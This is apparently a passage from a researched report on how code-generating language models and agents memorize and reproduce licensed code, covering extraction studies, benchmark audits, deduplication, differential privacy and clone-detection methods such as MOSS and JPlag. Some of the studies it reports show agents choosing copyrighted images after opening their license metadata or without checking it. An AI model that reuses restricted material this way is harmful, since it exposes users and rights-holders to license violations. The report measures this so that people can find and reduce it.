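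Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions were functionally memorized, depending on the model and dataset, and between 0.3% and 1.0% were counterfactually memorized near-verbatim. OLMo-3-32B had the highest functional rates, on Rust and C. One original function returned fixed values for particular cities. The target model's version had a different structure and a BLEU score of only 0.26, but it gave the same result on 80% of inputs, while the reference model's version matched on none. For OLMo-3-32B, the text measure missed 92.2% of the functions that the execution test flagged.

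Comparing against a reference model greatly reduced the measured rate of near-verbatim memorization. On one set of Python functions, OLMo-3-32B produced near-verbatim matches for 1.6%, but its earlier checkpoint already did so for 1.2%. Under the comparison, only 0.5% of the functions counted as memorized.

The reference models were only approximate, so the results could understate or overstate memorization. Some of the code had appeared in earlier training, so a reference model could already have memorized a function, which would then not count. But the target models had trained on other code since the checkpoint, so part of the measured difference may come from better programming skill. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that leaving out the docstring and filtering for meaningful logic reduce the problem. Because of the filter, the percentages are shares of selected training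 functions that a model completed when given the original context. They do not measure how often a model writes memorized code when a developer asks for something new.

### Whether memorized behavior is a licensing matter

Memorizing a function's logic mostly isn't a license risk, because copyright does not cover what a function does. An owner would more naturally use trade secret law to protect the kind of logic that Meeus and colleagues selected for, such as a company's trading rules.

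Still, some of the study's functional cases could involve infringement. Two functions can look alike and score below 0.75 on BLEU, since renaming a few variables may be enough to bring a close copy under that threshold. American courts can also find copying in a program's structure even when no lines match. The study doesn't report how many of these cases were disguised copies and how many were new code for the same job.

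The data on duplicates suggest that many of the functionally memorized functions were new code. For Python and OLMo-3-32B, these functions had on average 83 near-duplicates in the training data with similar meaning but different text, compared with 14 for ordinary functions, and fewer than one near-duplicate with similar text. A model trained on 83 versions of the same logic may have learned the logic without storing anyone's wording. Anyone who wrote one of those versions would also find it hard to show that the model copied theirs in particular.

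Code that matches the original's text but not its behavior matters more for licensing than the reverse. Of the OLMo-3-32B functions that the text measure flagged, 66.9% did not behave like the original. Some of these shared only boilerplate or a docstring, but others may have been copies with a bug, which are still copies. The near-verbatim range of 0.3% to 1.0% is therefore the better starting point for estimating license contamination, plus some unknown share of the functional cases.

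### What frontier models can recall

The models in these experiments are open and mostly small. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of the leading commercial models or obtain their earlier checkpoints, so the evidence about them is less controlled. One important piece of evidence is OpenAI's audit *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published in February 2026. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks based on bug reports from open-source Python projects. Each task has a reference solution, the fix a human developer originally wrote.

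OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the task description, the original fix and the tests, and it could change its prompts across 15 turns to draw out more details. Another model graded how much task-specific information each answer contained, and the strongest cases were also checked for signs that GPT-5 had revealed too much. All three questioned models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks.

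The fixes shown are very short. GPT-5.2 reproduced a two-line early return from the web framework Django, and Gemini reproduced a change to the end of a text pattern that occurs in two places. Claude quoted a two-line comment from the astronomy library Astropy and the four lines of code under it, which the fix had removed. Copyright would probably not protect the Django fix, since the hint in the prompt already contained half of its condition. The Astropy comment is stronger evidence of copying, as comments usually are.

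OpenAI gave no rate, so the audit shows that such recall happens but not how often. It also shows what models reproduce when the questioner already has the answer and keeps trying. On another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, the same procedure found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete fix verbatim. That result is from February and may not hold for newer models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), an October revision, reports that the public fixes are older than the models it tested. Its safeguards stop an agent from looking up a fix during the test but cannot rule out memorization.

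*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models recall tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Human experts revealed each bug report to a model piece by piece and checked its answers for details they had not yet revealed. Each model recalled parts of the fix or the tests for more than 18% of the tasks. The experts did not test unseen tasks as a control, so some of the recall may have been good guessing. But in a separate experiment, the researchers renamed and rearranged the code in each repository without changing what it does. Success rates fell by 6 to 14 percentage points on the familiar tasks but held steady on tasks newer than the models, so the models had evidently benefited from having seen the old repositories.

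An agent may be able to recall a fix and still write its own. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared agents' successful solutions to refactoring and test-writing tasks with the original developers' versions and found much less similarity than verbatim recall would produce.

Larger tasks can give a very different result. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models a written specification and an empty workspace, with no internet access, and asked for a complete software project. Each of the 186 specifications described a real public repository. The researchers split the generated code into overlapping 12-token windows and calculated the share that also occurred in the corresponding repository.

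| Model | Tasks solved | Tasks with over 50% overlap | Tasks with over 75% overlap | Highest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 30 | 13 | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 25 | 10 | 97.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 24 | 8 | 98.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 4 | 2 | 94.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 2 | 1 | 91.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 0 | 0 | 14.4% |

Seven other models also had no task above 50% overlap. The agents could not have fetched the code, so any copying came from the weights. Ding and colleagues did not include repositories that the models had never seen, and they measured overlap in only one run per model. But GPT-5.6 Sol serves as a rough baseline, since it solved nearly as many tasks as the two best Claude models and its overlap never exceeded 15%. An agent can evidently meet the specifications without reproducing the original text, so memorization is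 the most likely explanation for projects with 90% overlap.

This experiment is more worrying for users than OpenAI's audit because nobody asked the models to recall anything. The three Claude models at the top of the table exceeded 50% overlap on 13% to 16% of tasks. But these tasks asked for a replacement for a particular public project, and most everyday requests don't. The overlap brought little benefit. Claude Fable 5 did slightly worse on its high-overlap tasks than on the others, and the two Opus models did 5 to 10 percentage points better.

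### Model size, duplication and license headers

Two studies presented at a 2024 software engineering conference identified the main causes of memorization in code models. In *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) generated 20,000 outputs from CodeParrot, an early Python model, and searched its training data for identical runs of at least six lines. About 57% of the outputs contained such a run, compared with 43% for a version of the model with less than a tenth as many parameters. Snippets that occurred more often in the training data also occurred more often in the output, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

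*Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen, 2023) ran the 50-token test on several families of models. In the CodeGen family, the share of passages that a model completed exactly rose from 10% at 350 million parameters to 47% at 16 billion. The paper tested only passages that came from files with at least five duplicates on GitHub and that one CodeGen model had already completed from a longer prompt, so these rates do not apply to code in general.

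Larger models need fewer repetitions of a text to memorize it. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), a model with one billion parameters needed about 64 exposures to a text before it could reproduce much of it. Extrapolating from models of several sizes, the paper suggests that a 70-billion-parameter model might need only two or three. If that is right, a large model could memorize a GPL file that has only a handful of forks.

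Both 2024 studies found that models memorize license text especially well. In a sample of 381 memorized snippets from CodeParrot, 216 contained license or copyright text. This is unsurprising, because the same few licenses appear at the top of a huge number of files. Memorizing license text also does little to prevent contamination. A model can reproduce the MIT license perfectly and still be unable to supply the copyright line for a particular function, because that line differs from project to project. Studies that count license headers will also report a lot of harmless memorization.

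### Reducing memorization during training

Since duplication drives memorization, removing duplicates from the training data should reduce it. Developers do this routinely, with mixed results. Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested Pythia models on English text and extracted 72.8% of their preselected passages from the largest model trained on the original data, and 71.8% from its counterpart trained on deduplicated data. One explanation they offer is that deduplication removed only whole files, so passages repeated across different files remained. The deduplicated models also went through their smaller dataset more times. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports that deduplication helps, but that the total number of memorized sequences has still grown with model and dataset size.

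Meeus and colleagues found that textual near-duplicates predicted near-verbatim output, while differently worded versions of the same logic predicted functional memorization. They recommend removing both kinds of duplicates. For licensing, removing textual duplicates is more important, and deduplication has to catch functions copied into otherwise different files.

Differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from any single example. During training, the developer caps each example's influence on the weights and adds random noise. Formally, if two datasets $D$ and $D'$ differ in one example, a training procedure $A$ must satisfy, for every set $S$ of possible models,

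$$P(A(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(A(D') \in S) + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, adding one example can make an outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely, apart from that allowance. With $\varepsilon = 10$, the limit is about 22,000 times as likely, which is almost no guarantee.

Catal, Rani and Gall (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, tested this by fine-tuning six code models on 25 recent Python repositories. Even with $\varepsilon = 10$, the models memorized far less than after ordinary fine-tuning, and stricter settings reduced memorization only slightly further. The models' scores on HumanEval, a standard programming test, did not fall significantly.

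At $\varepsilon = 10$, the method reduced memorization of import statements by nearly 100% and license text by about 70%, but it reduced memorization of control flow, such as loops and conditions, by only about 20%. This unevenness is bad for licensing because control flow is more likely than an import list to contain an author's protected choices. The mathematical guarantee also covers one example at a time, so it weakens with every additional copy of a function in the data. Catal and colleagues applied the method only to fine-tuning, which cannot remove what a model memorized during its original training on a much larger collection of code.

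Developers can also try to suppress memorized functions after training. Meeus and colleagues tested several methods, all of which made the model somewhat less useful. The best compromise was to train the model to prefer a rewritten function with the same behavior over the memorized one. This may keep a company's source code from leaking word for word. But it could backfire for a project worried about licenses, because the rewritten function may still derive from the original, and a scanner that matches text would be less likely to find it.

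## How often generated code reproduces licensed code in ordinary use

A maintainer who merges an agent's work needs to know the incidence, which is the share of outputs in ordinary use that reproduce existing code. Extraction tests, including OpenAI's audit, only show what researchers can get a model to reproduce.

The rate of copying looks very different when measured per suggestion than when measured per week of use. In 2021 GitHub's Albert Ziegler checked 453,780 Python suggestions that an early version of Copilot had made to GitHub employees, before Copilot had a filter for matching code. He found that 473 of them, about 0.1%, shared a run of at least 60 words and symbols with the training data. Many were repeats, or lists and routines that most programmers would write the same way. Removing those left 41 cases, which he called recitations. That is about one in every 11,000 suggestions,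 or one for every ten weeks that a developer used the tool.

The unit of measurement matters even more for agents, because they deliver work in larger pieces. If one function in a thousand reproduces licensed code, a pull request (a proposed set of changes) with 20 new functions has a 2% chance of containing a copy, and a project with 2,000 has an 86% chance.

### LiCoEval and the models of 2024

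Xu and colleagues counted functions. For LiCoEval they collected 4,187 Python functions that have an explicit license and that many other projects have copied. They gave 14 language models the code and comments that come before a function's body, including its signature and docstring, and had each model write the body once with greedy decoding. A result counted as strikingly similar to the original if it met four conditions:

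- The original body has more than 10 lines.
- The original has a cyclomatic complexity above 3, which roughly means at least three branches or loops.
- The two bodies score above 0.6 on at least one of three measures of text similarity (BLEU, overlap of short token runs, and edit distance).
- The two bodies share at least one identical comment.

The researchers chose these thresholds by testing WizardCoder, an open model with public training data. They had it complete 10,000 functions from that data and 10,000 that were almost certainly not in it. Text similarity alone did not separate the two groups, because WizardCoder sometimes perfectly matched a short function from the second group. The four conditions together flagged 24 functions from the first group and none from the second.

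Some of that clean separation was guaranteed because the thresholds came from the same data. But the result held on another 20,000 functions, where the conditions flagged 31 of WizardCoder's outputs and two from a second model, all for functions in the training data. Five developers and three software lawyers then reviewed those 33 pairs without knowing where they came from. On average, they ruled out independent creation for 32.

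False alarms therefore seem rare. WizardCoder produced none in 10,000 fresh unseen functions, so its true rate is probably below 0.03%, although a more capable model might match unseen code more often. Nobody knows how many copies the conditions miss, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that there could be many. The 40-line decompression function would not have counted if the agent had dropped or reworded every comment, even if the rest of the code were identical.

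Across the 14 models, between 0% and 2.17% of the functions came out strikingly similar. For each match, the researchers asked the model which license applied. Six of the models illustrate the range:

| Model | Matches | Share of 4,187 | Correct license, permissive | Correct license, copyleft | LiCo score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral 22B | 91 | 2.17% | 77% of 87 | 0 of 4 | 0.360 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 | 2.01% | 71% of 79 | 2 of 5 | 0.571 |
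| GPT-4o | 47 | 1.12% | 85% of 41 | 0 of 6 | 0.385 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 37 | 0.88% | 0% of 36 | 0 of 1 | 0.142 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 0.02% | 0% of 1 | no matches | 0.714 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0 | 0% | no matches | no matches | 1.000 |

Copyleft functions make up 27% of the benchmark but only 25 of the 435 matches across all 14 models, or 6%. So for these models, the typical problem was a missing MIT or Apache notice. One likely reason for the low copyleft share is that some developers filter their training data. StarCoder2's developers removed copyleft code file by file, and that model had no copyleft matches.

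The last column is a score that Xu and colleagues designed to combine copying with knowledge of licenses:

$$\text{LiCo} = \frac{(1-N) + 2A_p + 4A_c}{7}$$

Here $N$ is the share of functions with a match, and $A_p$ and $A_c$ are the model's accuracy on permissive and copyleft licenses. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet this gives

$$\frac{0.989 + 2(0.854) + 4(0)}{7} = 0.385 \qquad \frac{0.980 + 2(0.709) + 4(0.4)}{7} = 0.571$$

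Claude copied almost twice as often as GPT-4o, but this lowered its score by only about 0.001 points. It outscored GPT-4o only because it gave the correct license for two of five copyleft functions. Without those two correct answers, it would have scored 0.343, below GPT-4o.

The formula also treats a missing accuracy score as perfect. Llama 3 8B had only one match and got its license wrong, but it still outscored Claude because it had no copyleft matches. The raw counts are better for comparing models' contamination risk.

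These models are now well out of date, and their rates may not apply to current ones. But Ding and colleagues still found copying in newer Claude models.

### When the file already contains copyleft code

A developer who asks for a new function usually has other code in the file, which can make copying more likely. Colombo, Mariani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code*. They took 7,347 Java methods of at least ten lines from 146 popular copyleft projects and asked GPT-4 for each one five times. They compared the answers with the originals using JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores small changes in wording, and treated similarity of 0.7 or more as suspicious.

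When the prompt contained only the method's signature and documentation comment, 1.48% of the methods averaged a similarity of at least 0.7 over the five attempts, and 3.35% reached 0.7 in at least one. These figures rose to 9.73% and 19.50% when the prompt also contained the rest of the original class. Among methods that were suspicious with the full class, adding just the getters and setters, which only read or change a stored value, roughly doubled the share of suspicious results compared with the bare signature.

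Colombo and colleagues conclude that accepting one piece of copyleft code makes the next suggestion more likely to come from the same source. If the maintainer of the archive library merges the GPL decompression function and then asks for a matching compressor, the agent already has part of the GPL project in its context. This is plausible, but the experiment probably overstates the effect. The researchers did not test methods that GPT-4 had never seen. Any good programmer given the rest of a class will write the missing method in the same style, with the same helper functions, and will sometimes arrive at nearly the same text.

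In their printed example of a match, GPT-4's code had a JPlag similarity of 1.0 to the copyleft code, but it may not have come from that project. Both solve a popular programming exercise about people bribing their way forward in a queue, and many near-identical solutions are online.

The higher figures also apply only to projects that already contain most of a copyleft class. A project whose existing code is original is closer to the 1.48% case, and even in that case the prompt included the original author's description of the method. Making the model's output more random by raising the temperature to its maximum only reduced the number of methods with a suspicious best match from 156 to 132, and such high settings tend to produce worse code.

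Colombo and colleagues cite an earlier study that put the chance of getting copyleft code from GPT-4 above 50% when the function's signature was in the training data. The gap between 50% and 1.48% is probably due more to prompts and thresholds than to the model.

### Overlap in code that agents write

An agent may write thousands of lines, run them and revise them, so its final code could resemble any one source less than a single completion would. Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues measured this resemblance in October 2026 in *ReproBAIT*, while studying whether agents can rebuild published AI tools for biology. Four agents each had 12 hours, training data, and either the abstract or the full text of the tool's paper. The agents could install software packages but had no other internet access.

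For the two tools with public code, the researchers measured the share of tokens in the agent's finished code that fell inside an exact match of at least 25 tokens with the original code. The highest average was 6.3%, for Claude Opus 5 rebuilding the protein design tool ProteinMPNN from its paper's abstract. Kimi K3 averaged 2.7% on the same tool with the full paper, and every other combination stayed below 2%. On RFdiffusion3, a newer tool, no average exceeded 0.3%.

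The difference between the tools fits what researchers know about duplication, since ProteinMPNN dates from 2022 and many people have reimplemented it, while RFdiffusion3 came out in September 2025. The low RFdiffusion3 figures also suggest that ordinary machine-learning boilerplate produces few matches of this length, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the 6.3%. In 1,000 lines of agent-written code, 6.3% would be about 63 lines' worth of tokens. Whether that is a licensing problem depends on what the matching code contains and whether it comes in one block, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues did not check licenses.

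A language model also read the agents' transcripts for signs of recalled details. It flagged 17 of 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN, 4 of 24 at RFdiffusion3, and 3 of 24 at a third tool. The third tool's code has never been public, so a flag does not necessarily mean that the agent remembered source code.

These overlaps are far smaller than the highest that Ding and colleagues found, perhaps because the biology agents could use any design that performed well instead of having to match a detailed specification. Everyday requests usually leave agents even more freedom, so 6.3% is probably high for ordinary work, although an average over three attempts is weak evidence.

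### When agents can fetch an existing solution

Neither of those experiments let agents browse the web, so they exclude retrieval. Benchmark designers treat retrieval as a real possibility. Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DevOps-Gym*, deleted the version history from their test repositories so that agents could not find the answers there. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, rebuilt each repository from scratch because an ordinary copy still contains the later fix, which a single Git command can reveal. Their agents could use the network but were not allowed to read the existing fix. The researchers discarded any run in which an agent did so, but did not report how many.

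A fix from a project's own history is usually under the project's own license, so copying it does not cause license contamination. An agent that copied fixes from someone else's repository in the same way would risk contamination.

The closest measurement of how agents treat licenses on material they find used photographs rather than code. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on tasks such as choosing the main image for a commercial website. The agents worked with a collection of 100 public-domain photographs and 100 similar-looking stock photographs under copyright. They could reliably tell the two kinds apart only by opening a file's metadata.

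When the request did not mention copyright, the agents picked a copyrighted image in 38% to 50% of runs, so the worst models did no better than the 50% expected by chance. Reminding the agents to respect intellectual property lowered the range to 10% to 25%. When users told the agents not to worry about licenses, the open-weight models picked copyrighted images more often than they did with no mention of copyright, but the proprietary models picked them less often, perhaps because the word "licenses" prompted them to check.

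Hui and colleagues read the records of 100 violations. In about 45 of them, the agent never opened the metadata. In about 25, the agent opened it but used the image anyway. Some of those agents assumed the user had already cleared anything in the project folder, and others looked at many images and lost track of which were restricted. An agent could make either mistake with code from a dependency's folder.

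The percentages themselves don't apply to code. Half of the images were off limits, while an agent may reuse open-source code if it follows the license. On the other hand, code samples on web pages often lack the clear label that every image had.

The direct way to measure incidence would be to search public code for matches to pull requests that agents have submitted to real projects. Yang and colleagues cite a catalog of more than 930,000 such requests. The analyses they cite examine which agent pull requests maintainers accept, revise or reject, not whether the code matches licensed code. A study of matches would need to compare dates, because the other project may have copied from the pull request. It would also need a comparison group of human pull requests to show how often ordinary code matches by coincidence.

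### How much people copy

*Ensuring Open Source Integrity* (Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) traced identical files across nearly all public repositories, using data up to March 2024. It found about 1.8 billion pairs of projects in which one had copied at least one file from the other. Based on the two projects' licenses, it rated 55% of the pairs as a high risk for noncompliance. The figure was 39% among pairs with at least ten copied files, which are more likely to reflect deliberate reuse.

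All of these pairs involve copying, so the 55% is an estimate of $p_{\text{breach}}$, the chance that a copy conflicts with the source's license, and not of how often people copy. Jahanshahi and colleagues cite earlier work on how common copying is, in which 80% of open-source projects had copied files from others.

In 605 million pairs, about three fifths of the high-risk total, neither project has a license. When code has no license, its author keeps all rights by default, so anyone who copies it needs the author's permission. LiCoEval could not detect this kind of contamination because it included only functions with an explicit license.

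The two studies also treat permissive code very differently. Jahanshahi and colleagues mostly counted copying from MIT and Apache projects as no issue and did not check whether the copies kept the notices. Permissive functions made up 94% of the matches in LiCoEval, so the same method would have ignored most of them. The 55% that Jahanshahi and colleagues reported could therefore be too low. It could also be too high, because a project may comply by stating a copied file's license inside the file, and a comparison of project-level licenses would miss that.

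Tools that only read a project's list of dependencies miss nearly all copied files. The researchers checked 57,341 high-risk pairs and found a declared dependency between the two projects in 2.43% of them. A project that relied on these tools was therefore already missing most of the code copied by humans before it used an agent.

These studies do not show whether agents copy more than people do, because the human study counts whole files copied between projects and the model studies count functions or tokens. A fair test would give people and agents the same programming tasks and run the same scanner over the results. Hui and colleagues did something similar with images. Their 176 human participants chose a copyrighted image about 36% of the time when nobody mentioned copyright, slightly less often than the best agents. When reminded about copyright, people almost stopped choosing copyrighted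 images, but agents did not. The human figures come from only about 15 people for each combination of task and prompt.

### Whether AI explains the rise in license conflicts

Black Duck, which audits software and sells scanning tools, publishes the most widely quoted figures on license problems in commercial code. Its report *When development outpaces security* (2026) found license conflicts in 68% of audited codebases. HeroDevs, which sells support for outdated open-source software, says in *68% of Codebases Contain License Conflicts* (2026) that this is up from 56% a year earlier, the largest rise in the series, and that "the driver is AI-generated code".

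The full report, Black Duck's *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2026), instead attributes the record level of conflicts largely to "the proliferation of third-party dependencies". It adds that the problems it describes are caused by the scale and speed that AI coding tools make possible, not by the tools themselves. Adding a third-party dependency differs from reproducing a memorized function without its license notice.

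The growth in dependencies is nearly large enough to explain the rise without any help from recalled code. The average application in the audits went from 911 open-source components to 1,180. Suppose that every component has the same independent chance of causing a conflict, and that 911 of them produce a conflict in 56% of codebases. Then 1,180 components would produce one in

$$1 - 0.44^{1180/911} \approx 65\%$$

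of codebases, which covers about nine of the twelve percentage points. This is only a rough calculation, since codebases differ greatly in size and conflicts cluster in certain packages. Agents may also have added some of the extra components, in which case AI did contribute, but not by recalling code.

Black Duck's audits could not establish what caused the license problems they found. They covered 947 codebases, many of them audited because a company was about to be sold, and did not compare codebases that used AI with ones that did not. The auditors found 84% of components through package managers and similar lists. The other 16% needed closer inspection, and that group mixes AI output with copied folders, snippets from websites and compiled files.

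The rate of license conflicts also depends on the unit counted. Black Duck's *2025 Open Source Risk in M&A by the Numbers* (2025) reports conflicts in 85% of acquisitions, compared with 56% of codebases in the same year's main report. One acquisition can include several codebases, and a single conflict in any of them counts.

### From a rate per function to a risk per project

The formula for repeated extraction attempts, $1-(1-p)^n$, also gives the chance that a project contains at least one match, where $p$ is the match rate per function and $n$ is the number of generated functions. This assumes that each function matches independently of the others. For 200 functions, a rate of 1% gives an 87% chance of at least one match, and a rate of 0.1% gives 18%. The expected number of matches is 2 at the 1% rate and 0.2 at the 0.1% rate.

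Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 2.01% rate in LiCoEval is too high an estimate for everyday work. In this formula, it would give a 98% chance of at least one match over 200 functions. But Xu and colleagues deliberately chose functions that appear in many projects (half come from files found in at least 54), and models memorize duplicated code best. They also gave each model the original signature and docstring, which a developer asking for something new would not have. And they excluded short and simple functions, which make up a large part of most projects and which copyright often does not protect.

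The strict definition of a match has the opposite effect, because copies without a shared comment do not count. Two invented assumptions show how much these unknowns matter. If only one in 50 functions that an agent writes is like those in LiCoEval, and the others are never copies, the rate falls to 0.04% and the chance for a 200-function project falls to 8%. If the four conditions also miss nine out of ten copies, the rate rises to 0.4% and the chance to 55%. No published measurement rules out either result.

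The assumption that copies occur independently is also doubtful. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, heavy copying was concentrated in a minority of projects, and Colombo and colleagues' results suggest that copying one method can make copying others from the same class more likely. If copies arrive in groups of five, a rate of 1% still produces an average of two matches per project, but only about 33% of projects would have any, compared with 87% if copies were independent. Each affected project would then have at least five functions to replace.

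## How clone detection finds copied code and what it misses

A person comparing the two files can see that the agent's 40-line decompression function matches the GPL original. A clone detector makes the same comparison across thousands of files, and many detectors allow for renamed variables. Detectors help much less when nobody knows which file to compare the function with, or when the agent has rewritten the code so heavily that little of the original text remains.

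### The four types of clone

Meeus and colleagues use the standard classification, which sorts clones by how far they differ from the original. Take this Python function, which expands data stored as pairs of a count and a value:

```python
def unpack(data):
    out = []
    for i in range(0, len(data), 2):
        out += [data[i + 1]] * data[i]
    return out
```

Given `[3, 7, 2, 5]`, it returns three sevens and two fives. A type 1 clone differs only in whitespace and comments:

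```python
def unpack(data):
    out = []
    # each pair is (count, value)
    for i in range(0, len(data), 2):
        out += [data[i+1]] * data[i]
    return out
```

A type 2 clone has different names:

```python
def expand(buf):
    result = []
    for pos in range(0, len(buf), 2):
        result += [buf[pos + 1]] * buf[pos]
    return result
```

In a type 3 clone, someone has changed, added or removed statements. This one rejects damaged input:

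```python
def expand(buf):
    result = []
    if len(buf) % 2:
        raise ValueError("odd length")
    for pos in range(0, len(buf), 2):
        result += [buf[pos + 1]] * buf[pos]
    return result
```

A type 4 clone does the same job with code of a different structure:

```python
def expand(buf):
    pairs = zip(buf[::2], buf[1::2])
    return [v for n, v in pairs for _ in range(n)]
```

All five versions give the same output for valid input. If the input has an odd number of values, `unpack` stops with an index error, the type 3 clone raises its own error, and the type 4 clone silently ignores the last value.

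A clone's type does not show how it came about. Two programmers could independently write nearly identical versions of `unpack`, and an agent could produce the type 4 clone with the original in its context.

### Matching runs of tokens

Universities use MOSS and JPlag to catch plagiarism in programming assignments. Moumoula and colleagues explain that both tools ignore layout, comments and variable names. Without those differences, `unpack` and its type 2 clone are identical.

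MOSS then reduces each program to a small set of numbers called fingerprints. The line `out += [data[i + 1]] * data[i]` has 15 tokens, so it contains 11 overlapping runs of five tokens. A hash function turns each run into a number, and the same run always gives the same number. Say the 11 numbers are

$$52,\ 18,\ 71,\ 33,\ 64,\ 27,\ 80,\ 45,\ 12,\ 59,\ 38$$

Storing every number would take too much space in a large collection. MOSS therefore uses a method called winnowing, which slides a window along the list and keeps the smallest number in the window at each position. With a window of four, the first two positions give 18, the next three give 27 and the last three give 12. MOSS stores only those three numbers for the line and looks for them in other programs.

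Winnowing guarantees that MOSS finds any run of at least eight tokens that two programs share. The programs then share four consecutive hashes, which fill a whole window, so both store the same smallest hash. More generally, with runs of $k$ tokens and a window of $w$ hashes, MOSS finds every shared run of at least $w + k - 1$ tokens. It ignores matches shorter than $k$ tokens, except in the rare cases where two different runs have the same hash.

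JPlag compares two programs directly. It finds the longest run of tokens they share, marks it as matched, and repeats this with the remaining tokens until no shared run reaches a minimum length, which for Python is 12 tokens by default. JPlag's tokens are coarse, with one for the start of a loop and one for an assignment, so a function as short as `unpack` may produce too few to match. In a longer function, an added check like the one in the type 3 clone splits the match in two, and JPlag still finds both parts if each is long enough. Someone who adds a useless statement every few lines can push all the runs below the minimum. Moumoula and colleagues cite recent work that makes JPlag more resistant to this.

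JPlag reports the share of each program's tokens that the matches cover, so the score depends heavily on what one compares. If two projects of 30,000 and 60,000 tokens share only a 300-token function, the matches cover 1% of the first and 0.5% of the second. Comparing the whole projects would show almost no similarity, even if the function were an exact copy. To find 40 copied lines, a maintainer has to look at individual matches rather than the overall score.

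### A Jaccard calculation

Jaccard similarity is the number of runs that two pieces of code share, divided by the number of different runs in both together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Imagine a copy of the same line that keeps every name except the counter `i`, which becomes `pos`. This time the names stay in the comparison. The counter is the 6th and the 14th token, and seven of the 11 runs include one of those positions. Four runs survive the change, such as `+ 1 ] ] *`. The similarity is therefore

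$$J = \frac{4}{11 + 11 - 4} \approx 0.22$$

Meeus and colleagues counted two functions as textual near-duplicates if they scored at least 0.4, so renaming one variable would hide this copy. Renaming a variable usually lowers the score less in a whole function, because few variables appear on every line. Replacing all names with a placeholder, as MOSS and JPlag do, would bring the score back to 1.

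MinHash estimates the same score without comparing the full sets. It hashes every run and keeps only the smallest hash for each program. Each run in the combined set is equally likely to have the smallest hash, so the chance that the two programs' minimums match equals their Jaccard similarity. Meeus and colleagues repeated this with 128 different orderings of the hashes. For the two lines above, about 28 of the 128 minimums would match, and the estimate would typically be off by about four percentage points.

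### Comparing structure and behavior

A parser can turn code into a syntax tree, in which a loop is a branch and the statements inside it are smaller branches. Some detectors count the branches that two trees share, and others count the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. The added check in the type 3 clone is a new branch, but the loop's branch stays intact. The type 4 clone has a very different tree because it contains no loop statement.

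Data-flow comparison tracks which values are used to compute others, so it can match code whose statements have been reordered, as long as each result still depends on the same values. CodeBLEU, a common measure, combines data flow with shared branches of the syntax tree and overlapping runs of tokens.

Embedding methods use a neural network to convert each function into a list of numbers, and functions with similar meaning should get similar lists. Another option is an LLM judge, a language model that reads two functions and scores how likely they are to behave the same way.

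The most direct test of behavior is to run both functions on the same inputs. Meeus and colleagues compared returned values, errors, printed output and changes to files. They required matching behavior on at least 80% of inputs, so the type 4 clone of `unpack` would pass if two of the ten test inputs had an odd length but fail if three did. Preparing real functions to run is the hard part, and without a coding agent the researchers got a conclusive result for only 12.8% of them. At two minutes per function, one agent would need about two weeks to check 10,000, not counting the time to find an original to compare with each one.

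The table shows what each method can usually find.

| Method | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinHash with names kept | Yes | If few names changed | If few statements changed | No |
| MOSS and JPlag | Yes | Yes | If long runs survive | No |
| Syntax trees and data flow | Yes | Yes | Usually | Sometimes |
| Embeddings | Yes | Yes | Usually | Sometimes |
| LLM judge | Yes | Yes | Usually | Often |
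| Running both functions | Yes | Yes | If behavior is unchanged | Yes, on the tested inputs |

Running code to compare its behavior is slow, so Meeus and colleagues tested whether faster methods could replace it. They used Python functions that OLMo-3 32B had completed, about 2% of which behaved like the originals, and set each method to wrongly flag 1% of the others. Text measures caught 26% to 29% of the true cases. The best language-model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, caught 68%, though it caught as few as 37% with a different prompt. Comparisons of syntax trees, data flow and embeddings also caught far fewer than the best judge.

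Ignoring names and comments helps detectors find renamed copies, but those details are often the best evidence of copying. If the agent's function included a ticket number from the other project's bug tracker, JPlag would ignore it. *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?* (Bifolco, Cassieri and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem with CCFinderSW, a detector for type 1 and type 2 clones. CCFinderSW found a 100% match between an assistant's Java code for a case-insensitive search and code on a web page, but human reviewers rejected the match because the names, fixed values and comments differed. The detector also missed likely sources. One tutorial contained the code that an assistant had written for listing permutations, but the code was split into several small pieces with explanations, and the detector scored the match at zero.

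### Why most alarms can be false

A 1% false-alarm rate produces many errors when copies are rare. Suppose a project has 10,000 generated functions and 100 of them are copies. A judge with the accuracy that Meeus and colleagues measured would catch 68 copies and miss 32. It would also flag 99 of the 9,900 other functions, so only 68 of its 167 flags, or about 41%, would be right. If only ten functions were copies, it would catch about seven and still raise about 100 false alarms, so about 6% of its flags would be right.

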